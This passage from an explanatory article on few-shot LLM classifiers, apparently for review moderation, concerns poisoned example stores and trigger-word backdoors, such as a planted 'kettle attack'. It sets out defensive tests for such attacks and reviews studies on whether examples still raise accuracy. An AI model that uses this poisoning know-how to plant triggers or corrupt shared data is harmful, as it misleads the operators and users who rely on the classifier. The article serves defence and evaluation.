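The operator could instead report accuracy for each product and kind of complaint, with enough labelled reviews in each group. This works only if the groups match the attacker's target. Accuracy by product would reveal the kettle attack, but might not reveal one aimed at every review that mentions a particular courier.

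### Tests that could expose an attack

A trigger is harder to find, because ordinary test inputs don't contain it. If a share q of the test inputs contains the trigger, then

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy with the trigger

When q is zero, the second term disappears, however badly the classifier does on triggered inputs. This is how GPT-4 could follow a rare-word trigger 89% of the time and still have a clean accuracy of at least 95%. Even if one test input in a thousand contained the trigger, measured accuracy could fall by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

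The operator therefore needs tests that expose the attack. The reasons for each test come from arithmetic and how the attacks work, not from trials on live pipelines.

The most direct test uses attacked inputs with known labels, kept apart from the examples and from any text used to tune the prompt. If none of n independently chosen attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 3 ÷ n, or about 1% after 300 failed attacks. The result doesn't extend to other kinds of attack, and the operator can't test a trigger word without knowing it. The operator can look for one by listing words that appear in the store almost entirely with one label, then adding each to test inputs that should get the other label.

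Removing examples can show where a wrong answer came from. If removing one example changes the answer, that example is worth checking. With eight triggered examples, though, removing one leaves seven, so it is better to remove all of one contributor's examples at a time. The software should also replace them with other examples, because the number of examples can change the answer even without an attack. Reordering helps mainly against a poisoned example that works only when it comes last, and it can also change the answer when no example is poisoned.

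The operator can do this more cheaply by running a zero-shot copy of the classifier beside the few-shot one and having a person review the inputs they label differently. This would catch many attacks that work through the examples, if the model classifies well without examples. It would miss an attack in the test input that works on both prompts.

Tests on a developer's own computer may use a clean copy of the example store, so the operator can test the store in use by inserting items with known labels into live traffic. If an attack affects 0.5% of inputs, a hundred random items have a 39% chance of including at least one affected input, and it takes about 600 to reach 95%. Choosing items for each product would take far fewer. The software must keep these items out of the example store. Otherwise, the search may retrieve an earlier copy of an item with the right label, and the test will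 pass because of that copy.

Finally, the operator can compare accuracy on prompts that contain a given contributor's examples with accuracy on those that don't. If the software picks examples at random, this is close to a controlled experiment. Someone who supplied 1% of the store appears in about 150 of every 1,000 prompts with 16 examples. If the error rate is 20% in those prompts and 8% in the rest, the gap is too large to attribute to chance. But if the operator tests 100 honest contributors this way, about five would look suspicious at the usual 5% threshold, so a bad score justifies checking a contributor's examples but doesn't prove an attack.

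The comparison is less fair when similarity search picks the examples, because the search may pick one person's examples mostly for difficult inputs. The operator would then have to rerun the same inputs with that person's examples replaced.

### Do examples still raise accuracy?

Examples made GPT-3 much more accurate on some tasks, which made the exposure to manipulation easier to justify. Newer models often gain less. In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared prompts containing no examples with prompts containing four, asking each model either to answer directly or to reason step by step first. The table gives accuracy without and with the examples.

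| Task | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, step by step | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 87.8% → 88.6% | 86.5% → 88.2% | 78.5% → 86.0% | 84.1% → 85.0% |
| Question types (TREC-QC) | 93.0% → 93.6% | 92.6% → 93.6% | 80.2% → 77.2% | 78.9% → 87.0% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 94.5% → 96.0% | 95.2% → 96.2% | 92.1% → 93.8% | 90.6% → 92.8% |
| Irony (SemEval-2018) | 85.4% → 86.7% | 85.5% → 89.0% | 49.1% → 61.7% | 66.5% → 78.2% |
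| Sarcasm (iSarcasmEval) | 82.8% → 83.9% | 82.9% → 86.0% | 32.1% → 43.9% | 58.6% → 72.2% |

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, gained between 0.6 and 3.6 points. The smallest gain is three of TREC-QC's 500 questions, so it may be noise. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, usually gained more. But when it answered directly, it was unusable for detecting sarcasm even with examples, scoring 43.9% on a two-label task where random guessing would get about 50%.

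Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, found that examples sometimes did serious harm. They tested five models on 200 news articles and scored them by macro-F1:

| Model | No examples | One | Two | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.553 |
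| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.781 |

The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were not statistically significant. Some of the harm may come from the prompt design. The task has four labels, so one or two examples can't show them all, and majority-label bias could push a model towards the labels it has seen. That can't explain Llama 4 Scout's low score with eight examples, which can include all four labels.

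The first version of the software that read the answers failed on long ones, and fixing it raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by up to 206%. An operator who sees accuracy drop should rule out this kind of fault before suspecting an attack.

More examples aren't always better. In He and colleagues' tests of up to 128 examples, small models usually did best with 16 to 32. They report that DeepSeek V3.1 did best with none and suggest that it generalises well enough to need little help. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), whose tests included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, found that too many examples lowered some models' accuracy at sorting software requirements.

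### Moderation and reasoning tasks

Results on harmful content are mixed. Citing earlier studies, the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes three to five labelled examples as critical for improving performance. In *Case as Judge* (2026), adding a fixed set of examples raised precision on hateful content from 50.9% to 65.4% and recall from 55.8% to 64.7%, with gains in every other category too. However, these prompts were baselines for the paper's own method, and the low zero-shot scores left much more room for improvement than GPT-5.2 had.

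In *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025), adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's recall from 84.4% to 93.8% but lowered its accuracy from 79.0% to 67.0% and its precision from 62.8% to 49.2%. These figures imply that about 32% of the messages were toxic. Per 1,000 messages, the examples therefore reduced missed toxic messages from about 50 to 20 and increased false alarms from about 160 to 310. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is for the operator.

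Adding worked solutions to a prompt can lower a reasoning model's accuracy on mathematics and science questions. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open models correct solutions to similar problems. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Accuracy fell less on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The models sometimes treated a similar problem as identical to the one they had to solve and copied its steps. A poisoned example could spread a planted step in the same way.

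*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that examples mostly didn't improve recent models' reasoning over zero-shot prompts, and mainly helped the models produce the expected format. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) argues that in-context learning does improve reasoning models, so the question isn't settled. Classifying reviews is also a different task from solving competition mathematics problems. GPT-5.2's gains were often larger when it reasoned first.

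### Zero-shot, fixed examples or a growing store

The model providers' advice partly reflects this. OpenAI's help page recommends starting with a zero-shot prompt and adding examples if it doesn't work. The programmer Simon Willison quotes similar OpenAI advice for reasoning models, including a warning that results may be poor if the examples don't match the instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is more favourable to examples, calling them one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* suggests starting with one example.

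Security adds a cost that these recommendations leave out. Let G be the accuracy that examples add, e the share of inputs that meet poisoned examples, L the accuracy lost on those inputs, and c the cost of a mistake the attacker chose, relative to an ordinary one. If the attack happens, examples are still worth having when

G > c × e × L

In the kettle attack, e is 0.5% and L is at most 100 points, so the attack lowers accuracy by up to 0.5 points. If the classifier gained as much from examples as GPT-5.2 did on film reviews, about 1.5 points, the gain and the loss would balance at c = 3. For a gain of 12 points, like Qwen3-8B's on sarcasm, they would balance at c = 24. If the operator thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance of an attack, these thresholds rise to 30 and 240.

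But the developer may be able to get the gain without this exposure. Guo and colleagues used only four examples, few enough for a developer to write and check by hand. The serious exposure comes from a store that outsiders can add to, so the fair comparison is between that store and a few fixed examples.

| Task | Measured effect of examples | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Clear topics or sentiment, strong model | 0.6 to 1.7 points for GPT-5.2 | Zero-shot |
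| Irony and sarcasm, strong model | 1.1 to 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 | A few fixed examples |
| Irony and sarcasm, small model | 12 to 14 points for Qwen3-8B | Fixed examples, or a stronger model |
| Harmful content | Varies with the model, and recall can rise as accuracy falls | Test both on recall and false alarms |
| Mathematics and science, reasoning model | Often none or harmful, but disputed | Zero-shot |
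| An organisation's own labels, as at Dosu | Not tested in these comparisons | A separate store, with review |

A growing store of corrections makes most sense in the last case, because the model can't know a company's private conventions, which may change. Even there, some corrections can become instructions. Once several corrections show that a late courier shouldn't count against a kettle, the shop can write that rule into the prompt and delete the examples. An outsider's false correction then has no effect unless the person who edits the instruction accepts it. But removing the examples doesn't stop attacks in the review itself, some of which also work on zero-shot prompts.
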